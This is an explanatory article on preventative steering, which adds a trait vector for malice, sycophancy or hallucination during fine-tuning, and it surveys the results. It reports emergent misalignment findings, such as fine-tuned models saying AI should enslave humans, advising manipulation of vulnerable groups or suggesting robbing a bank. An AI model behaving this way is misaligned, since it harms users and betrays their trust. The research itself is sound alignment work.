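# Preventative steering: adding a trait's activation vector during fine-tuning to stop a model acquiring the trait

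## Trait vectors, and how fine-tuning changes a model's character

Preventative steering is a way of training a language model on data that would otherwise give it an unwanted character trait, such as malice, flattery or a habit of making things up. During training, the developer adds a list of numbers representing the trait to the model's internal state, then stops adding it once training ends. Runjin Chen and colleagues, researchers in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the method in 2025. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) announced the work and described experiments on two small models with publicly downloadable weights, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

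### Fine-tuning, loss and gradients

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that could come next. Developers first train it on a large amount of text, then on examples of a helpful assistant answering questions. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it good at a particular job.

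The loss measures how badly the model predicts the training text. For each token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, and these values are averaged over the text. The loss is 0.69 for a token the model gave a 50% probability, 4.6 for one it gave 1%, and 0 for one it gave 100%.

To bring the loss down, the trainer computes its gradient, a list with one entry per weight that gives how steeply the loss rises as that weight grows. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step the other way:

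$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The trainer repeats this update for each batch of examples. In *Shifting the Gradient*, a study of how preventative steering works, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three passes through 4,681 conversations, in batches of 32. This took about 440 steps and about fifteen minutes on one GPU.

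In fine-tuning, any weight change that makes the training examples more probable lowers the loss. Such a change can give the model the skill the developer intended, but it can also shift the model's character to match the manner of the examples.

Grant and colleagues, like many others who fine-tune models, leave the original weights alone. They use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which freezes those weights and trains a small addition to them. In the notation of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $\tilde{d}$ columns becomes

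$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\tilde{d}$ columns, and $\alpha$ scales the addition. The rank $r$ is small. A matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million entries, while at rank 64 the two thin matrices have 512,000 between them. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the technique, reported a cut in trainable weights of up to 10,000 times. Grant and colleagues used rank 64 and $\alpha = 128$, so their addition counts double.

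### Activations and the residual stream

A model's weights stay the same from one question to the next, while its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, differ for every text. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Each of its layers (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28) then reads the current vector, computes something from it, and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The model keeps one total for each token, with hundreds to tens of thousands of entries, and after the final layer it converts the last token's total into probabilities for the next token.

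Layers change the residual stream only by adding to it, so a researcher can add to it too. If they add a vector after layer 20, later layers process it as if layer 20 had produced it, and it stays in the stream unless one of them cancels it.

Many properties of a text correspond, at least roughly, to directions in a model's activation space. The further the activation lies along the direction, the stronger the property. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reviews the evidence for this, which covers sentiment, truthfulness and the refusal of requests. Braun thinks it is almost certainly false that *all* properties work this way, so a direction for a trait is an approximation that needs to be tested for each trait and each model.

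Researchers can compute a gradient for activations as well as for weights. The activation gradient shows which small change in the residual stream would lower the loss on a given example. Training alters only the weights, so it cannot make that change directly, but the gradient still shows the direction in which the example pushes the activations.

### How data can teach a trait nobody asked for

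Some training sets contain explicit examples of a trait. Grant and colleagues used conversations from the original persona vectors project, which had prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be evil and filtered its answers for the most malicious. In the first conversation, a user asks for psychological techniques to help someone become more open to different perspectives. The malicious answer recommends gaslighting, isolation and threats, whereas an ordinary one recommends active listening and intellectual humility. Training on this set raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's malice score from 0 to 91.7 out of 100 on questions that were not in the set. Asked about conflicts between groups, the trained model advised picking out the most vulnerable group and manipulating it. Training on a milder set of malicious answers instead raised the score to 34.3.

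Fine-tuning on narrow data can change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas, which is more surprising than a model becoming cruel after training on thousands of cruel answers. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability and did not mention it. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, it also asserted that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave illegal advice. On eight open-ended questions it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. For GPT-4.1 the figure was about 50%. Betley and colleagues use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that follows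 fine-tuning on narrow bad data.

In Betley and colleagues' control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code in the same format did not have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. They infer that the effect depends on the intent implied by the assistant's answers, not only on their content. A later post by the persona vectors team, *follow up experiments on preventative steering*, makes a similar point. A model can lower the loss on the training examples either by learning to "write code with vulnerabilities" or by learning to "be the type of assistant who would deceive users".

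Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers to harmless questions can be enough to make it misaligned. A model that Anthropic's team trained on mistaken solutions to school maths problems expressed malice, flattered its users and invented facts. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asked a GPT-4o model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice for ways to make money quickly, and its list began with "Rob a bank". Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, sorted wrong maths answers into five grades, from mostly correct to nonsensical, and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each. When the model was trained on the mildest grade, 4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned; when it was trained on the worst, over 60% were. The less the model had believed the answers before training, the more misaligned it tended to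 become, with a correlation above 0.8 in each of the four subjects they tried.

Emergent misalignment does not appear in every model, though. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on twelve open models. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, showed the effect consistently across two random seeds. They also point out that the eight questions behind the 20% figure were chosen after the fact, and that GPT-4o's rate was 6% on the 48 questions fixed in advance. They report that the misalignment appears late in training. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping earlier would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the coding skill. Betley and colleagues, who followed a 32-billion-weight model through training, had been more pessimistic about early stopping. Training on openly malicious data is a cruder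 way to change a model's character, but a much more dependable one. It raised the malice score above 90 in all four models that Grant and colleagues tried, the smallest with 4 billion weights.

In these cases, fine-tuning seems to shift the model's activations along a shared direction. OpenAI's researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, to find features that grew more active in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on incorrect data. In ordinary text, one of these features responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "misaligned persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations reduced such answers.

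### Building a trait vector

Chen and colleagues' method finds such a direction for a trait chosen in advance, without needing a sparse autoencoder. They call the direction a persona vector, though "trait vector" is a plainer name. Their software generates the prompts automatically from the trait's name and a short description. Grant and colleagues describe the remaining steps for malice as follows.

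1. Collect questions that could bring out the trait, without demanding it.
2. Have the model answer each question twice. For one answer it gets the instruction "You are an evil assistant." and one of five more detailed instructions to be cruel or manipulative. For the other it gets "You are a helpful assistant."
3. Have a second language model, the judge, score both answers for malice from 0 to 100. Keep the pair only if the answer under the evil prompt scores at least 50 and the neutral one scores below 50.
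4. Record the residual stream at every layer for each answer that remains, and average it over the tokens of the answer. The tokens of the prompt stay out of the average.
5. At each layer, average over all the malicious answers, average over all the neutral ones, and subtract.

In symbols, if $K$ is the set of pairs that passed the filter and $\bar{h}_\ell(x)$ is the average activation at layer $\ell$ over the tokens of answer $x$, the trait vector at that layer is

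$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{i \in K} \bar{h}_\ell(x_i^{\text{trait}}) \; - \; \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{i \in K} \bar{h}_\ell(x_i^{\text{neutral}})$$

Both answers in a pair deal with the same question in the same language, so the subtraction tends to cancel whatever they share and leave mostly the difference in character. The procedure yields one vector per layer, and the user picks which layer's vector to use. Grant and colleagues use layer 20 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

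The choice of contrast affects what the vector represents. For malice and hallucination (making things up), the second prompt is neutral. For sycophancy (insincere flattery and agreement), the second prompt also includes an instruction to do the opposite, so the vector runs from deliberately unflattering answers to flattering ones, with ordinary behaviour somewhere in between.

### Checking the vector

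A difference of averages always exists, whether or not it has anything to do with the trait. The standard check is to add the vector to a model that nobody has fine-tuned and see how it behaves. Researchers call this steering: at the chosen layer, for every token, they replace the activation $h_\ell$ with

$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \epsilon v_\ell$$

where the steering coefficient $\epsilon$ sets the dose. A coefficient of 1 adds the whole average gap between trait answers and neutral ones. When Anthropic's team steered with the malice vector, the model started to talk about unethical acts; with the sycophancy vector it flattered the user, and with the hallucination vector it made up information.

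The check matters because the recipe can fail. Grant and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small, newer model from Alibaba, with the same instructions to act evil. The judge rated none of the model's 1,000 answers as evil. The highest score was below a millionth of a point, and nearly all the answers were explicit refusals, so no pair passed the filter. The direction they could extract separated refusals from normal answers and had little to do with malice. Steering with it produced incoherent text, and adding it during training gave no protection.

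To get around Qwen3-4B's refusals, the researchers took 759 pairs of malicious and neutral answers from a more compliant model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They fed these through Qwen3-4B and computed the averages from its own activations. The resulting vector did induce malice, with a score of 42.8 at a coefficient of 2. So a model that refuses to produce cruel text can still have a usable direction for it. The recipe may be harder to apply to models with stronger safety training, which are likely to refuse often.

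Steering is a rough test even of a sound vector, because its effect varies from question to question and it fails altogether for some behaviours. Braun tried to predict where it fails, using 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and found steering more reliable when the activation differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions. Checking for this alone would probably not have caught the error on Qwen3-4B, since refusals may well differ from normal answers in a consistent way. Strong steering also damages the text. OpenAI's researchers noted that steered answers sometimes became incoherent or broke off. A vector can also fail the test and still be useful in training. When Grant and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B with a pirate-speech vector, the model produced almost no pirate speech (a score of 0.1), but the vector still protected it during fine-tuning.

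### Measuring character and competence

Most of the evidence on preventative steering comes as three numbers. One of them, the trait expression score, measures how strongly a model shows the trait. Grant and colleagues ask the model 20 open-ended questions and collect ten answers to each, with some randomness in the wording. A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, rates each of the 200 answers from 0 to 100 against a written description of the trait. Each answer's score is the average of the judge's most likely ratings, weighted by their probabilities, and the model's score is the average over all answers. A middling score usually means that some answers show the trait strongly and others show little or none of it. In one fine-tuned model that averaged about 33, roughly 30% of the answers scored 50 or more, while others to the same question were entirely harmless.

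The coherence score, also from 0 to 100, rates whether an answer is well formed and fits the question, regardless of whether it is harmful. It helps identify models that are harmless only because they are broken. When Grant and colleagues trained with an excessively large coefficient of 100, the model produced strings of programming terms, which scored 0 for both malice and coherence. Betley and colleagues instead use a coherence rating to discard incoherent answers, then report the percentage of the remaining answers that are misaligned. Their 20% therefore measures something different from an average score of 20.

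When a language model scores answers, the order of two models is reliable if the same judge scored both, but a 30 from one judge and a 38 from another may describe the same behaviour. Grant and colleagues had five judge configurations, built on four different models, rate the same 3,200 answers. The configurations ranked the sets of answers almost identically, but GPT-4.1-mini was the most lenient, with scores about ten points below the median. In a larger check, the open model Llama-3.3-70B re-scored 192,000 answers. Its scores were typically eight points higher than GPT-4.1-mini's, and as much as 32 points higher for some models with middling scores. Yet it significantly reversed none of the 5,005 significant differences between models that GPT-4.1-mini had found. Judges agree less about coherence. In the malice experiments, GPT-4.1-mini rated 3.8% of answers below 50, and Llama-3.3-70B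 rated 9.1% below 50.

The third number is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school, university and professional subjects. Researchers use it to check whether an intervention has damaged what the model knows. Scoring requires no judge, since every question has a fixed correct answer, but the score does not measure character. The models that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained on wrong answers kept nearly all of their MMLU accuracy, including those that gave misaligned answers more than half the time.

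## Adding the vector during training and removing it afterwards

Steering a finished model changes its behaviour for as long as the vector is being added. Preventative steering adds the vector during fine-tuning, while the weights are still changing. The data and the rest of the fine-tuning procedure stay the same.

### The procedure

At the chosen layer $\ell$ the arithmetic is the same as in ordinary steering. Grant and colleagues write it as

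$$\tilde{h}_\ell = f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \epsilon v$$

Here $f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$ is the layer's normal output. With $\epsilon = 0$ this is undefended training, the same fine-tuning with no vector.

Their main run on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and malicious data goes as follows.

1. Compute the malice vector from the original model, at the output of the 20th of its 28 layers, and freeze it. It keeps the same value for the whole run, even though the model around it changes.
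2. Freeze the model's own weights and attach LoRA adapters of rank 64 to the seven weight matrices in each layer. Four of these belong to attention, which moves information between tokens, and three to the part that processes each token separately.
3. Run a batch of 32 conversations through the model, each cut off at 512 tokens. When layer 20 produces its output, add $2v$ to the residual stream at every token, including the tokens of the user's question. Layers 21 to 28 continue from the shifted values.
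4. Compute the loss over all tokens and its gradient with respect to the adapter weights. Update those weights and nothing else. The optimiser is AdamW, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.00001.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for three passes through the data.
6. Stop adding the vector. The finished model is the original weights plus the trained adapter.

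The code usually adds the vector with a forward hook, a small function that runs each time a layer produces its output. Step 6 deletes the hook and subtracts nothing from the trained model. Subtracting the vector while the model generates text is a separate method called inference-time steering.

The vector affects learning only indirectly. Since $\epsilon v$ is a constant, the gradient passes back through the addition unchanged. But the addition shifts the input to layers 21 to 28, which changes the model's predictions and errors, and therefore the gradient that reaches the adapters. The adapters in layers 21 to 28 also train entirely on shifted inputs, which they no longer receive once the hook is removed.

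### Layers, coefficient and tokens

Grant and colleagues add the vector at a single layer, and on other models they use the layer at the same relative depth. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, also steer at one layer but choose it separately for each trait. They use layer 20 for sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and layer 16 for both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had no earlier choice to follow for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 48 layers, so they scaled the depths up to layer 34 for sycophancy and layer 27 for hallucination. They note that these may not be the best layers.

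In *follow up experiments on preventative steering*, the persona vectors team steered at every layer at once while teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct new facts. A coefficient of 1.25 was enough to bring hallucination back to its level before training. When Grant and colleagues steered at one layer and trained on openly hallucinated answers, even a coefficient of 9 only lowered the hallucination score from 99.3 to 86.0. The training data differed, so this is weak evidence that steering at every layer works better. But it does show that a coefficient is hard to interpret without knowing which layers were steered.

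The length of the vector also matters. Grant and colleagues use the raw difference of averages. Some other methods first rescale the vector to a standard length, so their coefficients are on a different scale.

Grant and colleagues chose the steering coefficient by measuring its effect on a harmless habit. They rewrote every malicious training answer in capital letters, so that the model would learn both malice and a typing style. A selective defence should block the malice but not the capitals. After undefended training, 99.4% of the letters in the model's answers to held-out questions were capitals. The figure was 97.2% with a coefficient of 1, 50.8% with 2 and 11.5% with 3. They settled on 2 because it blocked the capitals about as much as the prompt-based defence they wanted to compare it with. The standard setting therefore removes about half of a style unrelated to malice, and a developer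 who wants stronger protection will probably lose more of what the data were supposed to teach.

The steering coefficient can also affect behaviours other than the steered trait. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on hallucination data and varied the coefficient of the hallucination vector. Raising it from 0 to 3 cut the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, from 72.3% to 4.4%. Hallucination fell much less and stayed above 70%. With the sycophancy vector on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate rose slightly, from 8.2% to 11.9%.

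Preventative steering requires choosing which tokens to add the vector to and which tokens to include in the loss. Grant and colleagues use every token for both, so the model also trains on predicting the user's words while the malice vector is added. The common alternative is to compute the loss only on the assistant's answer, as OpenAI's fine-tuning service does. In that case, it may make sense to add the vector only to the answer as well, because adding it to the question changes how the model reads the question.

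### Why add the vector instead of subtracting it?

Preventative steering pushes the model towards the bad trait during training, whereas a developer who wants a less malicious model would naturally think of subtracting malice. Anthropic called the method "somewhat counterintuitive". Its explanation is that the model no longer has to change its personality to fit the training data, because the developer has already supplied the change.

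A one-number example shows how the sign works out. It is an illustration and leaves out most of what happens in a real model. Let $a$ be the model's own trait level, which starts at 0, and let $s$ be the amount the developer adds. Suppose the training data fit best when the total trait level is 1, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(a + s - 1)^2$$

Only $a$ can learn. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $a + s - 1$, so each training step is

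$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\,(a + s - 1)$$

The steps shrink to zero as $a$ approaches $1 - s$. Each step multiplies the distance between $a$ and $1 - s$ by $1 - \eta$, so with a learning rate of 0.1, about half a percent of the distance is left after fifty steps. Training brings $a$ to the same value whatever its starting value. The developer then removes $s$, so users get the model with $a$ alone.

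| Added amount $s$ | Loss at the start | First push on $a$ | $a$ after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | up | 2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | up | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | up | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | down | −1 |

With no vector added, the model learns the whole trait, and at $s = 0.5$ it learns half. At $s = 1$ the starting loss is lowest because the model with the vector already fits the data, so training leaves the model unchanged. At $s = 2$ the total contains too much of the trait, so training pushes the model's own level below zero, where it stays after the vector is removed. Subtracting the vector during training has the opposite effect. At $s = -1$ the model's own level must rise to 2 to offset the subtraction.

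Some of this carries over to real models. On malicious data, Grant and colleagues found that the loss at the start of training was lowest at a coefficient of 0.75, close to the coefficient of 1 in the example. The gradient along the malice vector changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. The model's initial malice score also had little effect on its final score. With a coefficient of 2, a model that began at 0 finished training at about 33, and one that began at about 92 finished at about 30.

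The example predicts none of the trait at $s = 1$, but the model trained with a coefficient of 1 still scored 63.3 for malice. A single number could mislead here for at least three reasons.

- **Later layers.** In the example only $a$ learns. In the real run, layers 21 to 28 train too, and they can learn to write malicious text from a residual stream that contains no extra malice.
- **Other directions.** The trait vector is one direction among thousands, and a model can become cruel by moving along others. After training with a coefficient of 2, the model's activations lay further from malice along the vector than the original model's did, as the example predicts for $s = 2$. Yet the model scored 33.3 and the original scored 0.
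- **Many tokens.** The vector adds the same amount at every token, but the tokens of a malicious answer are not equally malicious. The dose will be too large for a word like "the" and too small for the word that carries the threat.

The malice score also cannot go below 0, so a model that ended at $a = 0$ and one that ended at $a = -1$ would get the same score.

### The vaccine comparison

Anthropic loosely compares the method to a vaccine because a dose of "evil" during training makes the model more resilient to malicious training data. In NBC News' *Scientists want to prevent AI from going rogue by teaching it*, Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the persona vectors work, agreed that the comparison sounds risky but argued that the model should not be able to retain the trait. He prefers the analogy of "giving a model a fish instead of teaching it to fish". The vector supplies the trait during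 training, so the model doesn't need to learn it, and the developer then removes the vector.

A vaccine also keeps protecting people after the injection, but the arithmetic above gives no reason to expect preventative steering to protect a model in later training runs. If a developer trains the one-number model with $s = 1$, then trains it again on the same data with $s = 0$, it ends at 1, like a model that never had the vector. On this picture, a developer who fine-tunes again on bad data has to add the vector again.

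Lindsey's fish analogy also has a limit, since it fits only small coefficients, where the vector supplies part of the change that training calls for and the model learns the rest. At $s = 2$ the model learns to shift in the opposite direction from the vector, which looks more like an immune response. Grant and colleagues' standard coefficient is well above the point of lowest loss, so the vaccine analogy may better describe the setting they use.

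### Other methods that intervene on activations during training

**Subtracting the trait vector during training** is the same procedure with a negative coefficient. In the one-number example, this should encourage the trait, because the model has to learn extra malice to cancel the subtraction. That is a prediction from the arithmetic, not an experimental result. Inference-time steering also subtracts the vector, but it does so after training, when the weights are fixed.

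**Concept ablation fine-tuning** removes a direction from the activations during training instead of adding one. For a unit vector $\hat{v}$, it replaces each activation $h$ with $h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$, which sets the component along $\hat{v}$ to zero. The model's predictions then no longer depend on that component, so no gradient flows through it. After training, the developer stops removing the direction.

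Deleting a trait's direction during fine-tuning and adding more of it can both protect a model, though they seem like opposites. The persona vectors paper suggests that the two may sometimes amount to the same thing. If a model's ordinary activations have a negative component along the malice vector, setting that component to zero moves them towards malice, as preventative steering does. Concept ablation fine-tuning both deletes the component and blocks the gradient along it, and experiments on a Qwen model and a Mistral model tested the two effects separately. With only the deletion, one model did nearly as well as with the full method and the other got no protection. In the second model, blocking only the gradient recovered most of the benefit. So the method seems to act like steering in some models, while blocking the gradient matters more in others. Why models differ is an open question.

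Blocking the gradient does not always help. Grant and colleagues trained a model for one pass through openly malicious data, removing the gradient's component along the malice vector at every layer. The model scored 89.6 for malice, compared with 90.0 without the removal. It may have had too many other ways to learn the trait from those data.

**BLOCK-EM** leaves the activations alone and makes certain changes to them expensive. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice until it showed emergent misalignment. They then used a sparse autoencoder to look for features at layer 20 that had changed. They kept 20 features that could cause misalignment in the original model when steered one way and reduce it in the misaligned model when steered the other way. Finally they fine-tuned the original model again with an extra term in the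 loss. For a feature $k$ that rises with misalignment, the term is

$$\lambda \, \max\!\left(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\right)^2$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's activation in the model under training, $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original on the same text, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The penalty is zero unless the feature rises above its original level. Features that fall with misalignment get the mirror image.

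In the one-number example with $s = 0$, the penalty $\lambda \max(0, a)^2$ makes training end at $a = 1/(1 + 2\lambda)$. A large $\lambda$ brings the trait close to zero but never below it, whereas too much preventative steering drives it negative. The real penalty worked well over short training. Averaged over six kinds of narrow bad data, one setting cut emergent misalignment by 93%, and the models still gave the narrow bad advice from their training almost as often as before. Ustaomeroglu and Qu, who designed BLOCK-EM, also ran preventative steering on the same six tasks and found that BLOCK-EM removed more misalignment for the same loss of narrow skill. Their comparison covers emergent misalignment, not openly malicious data.

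BLOCK-EM also needs more preparation. Finding the features requires producing a misaligned model first, although features found with financial advice also worked for the other kinds of data. Each training step then runs the frozen copy as well as the model. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment came back even with strong penalties, apparently because the model began using other features in the same layer that the penalty did not cover.

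*Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) uses the procedure of preventative steering to help a model learn a skill rather than to stop it acquiring a trait. (This is Tiejin Chen, not the Runjin Chen of the persona vectors work.) The researchers built vectors that point from a model's own answers to the reference answers in its training set. They added the vectors at a middle layer during fine-tuning, on answer tokens only, and left them out at test time. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 59.1% after plain fine-tuning and 62.9% with a single average vector. It reached 64.1% when each example had its own vector and the activation was rotated towards the reference answer, which keeps the activation's length the same. Random vectors lowered the score to 54.8%. Gains on coding problems were small or absent.

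Tiejin Chen and colleagues give an explanation close to Anthropic's. The vector supplies the style and format of the reference answers, so training can change the weights mainly to make the answers correct. As evidence, they report that plain fine-tuning moved the model's activations along the vector, while fine-tuning with the vector moved them in an almost perpendicular direction. Adding the vector again at test time made the model worse. Whoever runs the training still has to choose what the weights should not learn, which is a way of writing in Chen's method and a trait such as malice in preventative steering.

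**Vector-steered policy optimisation (VSPO)** also uses a vector during training, but to teach the behaviour that the vector represents. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. In *VSPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model answers each question several times, with the vector added at coefficients from −0.3 to 0.3. The reward for each answer is its correctness plus an amount proportional to its coefficient, so correct answers that show more of the behaviour get the highest reward. The behaviours tested include expert-level explanation and resistance to misleading context.

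When a model writes answers with the vector added and is then trained on them without it, the update makes the model more likely to produce those answers without the vector, so the behaviour ends up in the weights. Preventative steering instead uses text fixed in advance and adds the vector during the update, which is why the same kind of vector can keep a behaviour out of the weights.

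## How much of the unwanted trait the method prevents

Anthropic trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that would normally make them malicious, sycophantic or prone to making things up. Its announcement reports that preventative steering kept their behaviour good, with "little-to-no degradation" in MMLU scores. Other researchers have since found that the effect varies a lot between traits and between models.

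### Seven traits on one model

The widest set of results comes from Grant and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on data for seven traits, both with and without adding the trait's vector at layer 20. For malice, sycophancy and hallucination, they used the most extreme training sets from the original persona vectors project. They made the other four sets themselves. For pirate speech, Spanish and optimism, they instructed the model to answer harmless questions in that manner, then trained on the answers without the instruction. For capitals, they converted ordinary answers to upper case.

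| Trait | Original model | Undefended training | Training with the vector | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | 0.0 | 91.6 | 32.8 | 2 |
| Sycophancy | 1.6 | 94.2 | 37.1 | 2 |
| Hallucination | 20.4 | 99.3 | 86.0 | 9 |
| Pirate speech | 0.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 2 |
| Spanish | 1.2 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 2 |
| Capitals | 0.0 | 97.8 | 0.0 | 2 |
| Optimism | 77.7 | 88.7 | 67.5 | 2 |

These scores measure trait expression from 0 to 100. The original model already scores 20.4 for hallucination and 77.7 for optimism, so a fairer measure is the share of the rise above the starting level that the vector prevented. It prevented 64% of the rise in malice, 62% in sycophancy, 17% in hallucination, and all of it in pirate speech, Spanish and capitals. Optimism ended ten points below the original model's score. Coherence stayed above 86 in every steered model, so the reductions are not a result of incoherent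 output.

A third of the malice remains at a coefficient of 2, but stronger steering removes most of it. At a coefficient of 9, malice fell to 2.8 and sycophancy to 3.2. The reason to stay at 2 is that stronger steering does more harm to other learning, which the capitals test below measures. Steering also worked better on less extreme data. On the milder malicious set, which raised an unsteered model's malice score to 34.3, a coefficient of 2 held it to 1.3. On the more extreme set, computing the loss only on the assistant's answers made almost no difference, and the steered model scored 33.9.

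Most of the malice that the model acquires despite the vector appears early in training. Grant and colleagues tested the model every 50 steps and found that the malice score jumped near the start and then levelled off, so shorter training would probably not have reduced the malice much.

The vector also has to suit the trait. The malice vector needed a coefficient of 5 to lower the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector lowered it to 56.2 at a coefficient of only 1.5. The sycophancy vector gave little protection against malice. Even at a coefficient of 5, it left the malice score at 81.4, compared with 91.7 for undefended training. The two vectors have similar lengths at layer 20, so the size of the added vector does not explain the asymmetry. Developers need some idea in advance of what the model will learn from the data, because guarding against the wrong trait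 may give partial protection or almost none.

Tang and colleagues tested sycophancy independently and got weaker protection on the same model. They also steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at layer 20, with a larger coefficient of 3, but the sycophancy score after training was still 59.8. It is unclear why the protection was weaker. With the same coefficient, the score was 27.9 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 76.4 on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Training without a defense raised the scores of all their models to between 89 and 100. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but the spread from 28 to 76 is probably too wide to be noise alone.

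### Malice on three other models

Grant and colleagues repeated the malice experiment on three more models, each with its own trait vector at the same relative depth. They used the capitals test to choose a new coefficient for each model.

| Model | Undefended training | Coefficient chosen | Score at that coefficient | Score at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91.6 | 2 | 32.8 | 2.8 |
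| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 90.4 | 2 | 42.2 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 92.6 | 3 | 62.5 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.9 | 6 | 55.8 | 23.1 |

The vector reduced malice in every model and worked best on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model used in most work on the method. At the chosen coefficients, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and Llama still learned more than half the malice they would have learned without the vector.

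Coefficients do not carry over well between models, because the vectors differ in length and effect. Even at a coefficient of 6, steering prevented less of the trait in Llama than it did in Qwen2.5-7B at 2. Llama also lost more coherence under strong steering. At a coefficient of 9, its coherence score fell to 78.6, from 90.6 after fine-tuning without steering, while the two other new models stayed above 85. Someone applying the method to a new model would have to search for a coefficient, and the one they settle on might still let the model acquire much of the trait.

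### The capitals test

A vector strong enough to stop the model learning anything would also stop it learning malice. Grant and colleagues check for this with the capitals test, in which they put every malicious training answer in upper case and see whether the model still learns to write in capitals.

Their full results on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appear below. The last column shows the share of capital letters in the model's answers. These figures differ by a few points from the ones quoted earlier for choosing the coefficient because those came from a separate set of questions.

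| Coefficient | Malice | Coherence | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 80.3 | 98.5% |
| 0.5 | 81.9 | 79.8 | 99.2% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 79.1 | 96.5% |
| 1.5 | 45.7 | 78.7 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 82.6 | 57.9% |
| 2.5 | 21.6 | 85.6 | 21.7% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 86.8 | 11.5% |
| 6 | 4.3 | 90.5 | 4.1% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 89.3 | 11.0% |

At low doses the method is selective. A coefficient of 1 removes about a third of the malice and costs almost none of the capitals. At 1.5 it removes half of the malice and 18% of the capitals. The advantage then shrinks quickly, and at 2.5 the vector blocks malice and capitals in the same proportion, a little over three quarters of each. Ordinary English prose contains a few percent of capital letters anyway, so the 4.1% at a coefficient of 6 means that the model has learned essentially none of the style. (The rise back to 11.0% at a coefficient of 9 has no obvious explanation.)

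No coefficient nearly eliminates malice in this model while still letting it learn to write in capitals. Coefficients of 6 and 9 give the best malice scores, but mostly by preventing the model from learning what the data contain. This also raises coherence, because the model goes back to writing something like its original answers.

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, MMLU accuracy changed by at most 2.1 percentage points as the steering coefficient rose from 0 to 3. This is good evidence that steering preserves existing knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the model learned the new material, because a model that learned nothing from fine-tuning would keep its old MMLU score.

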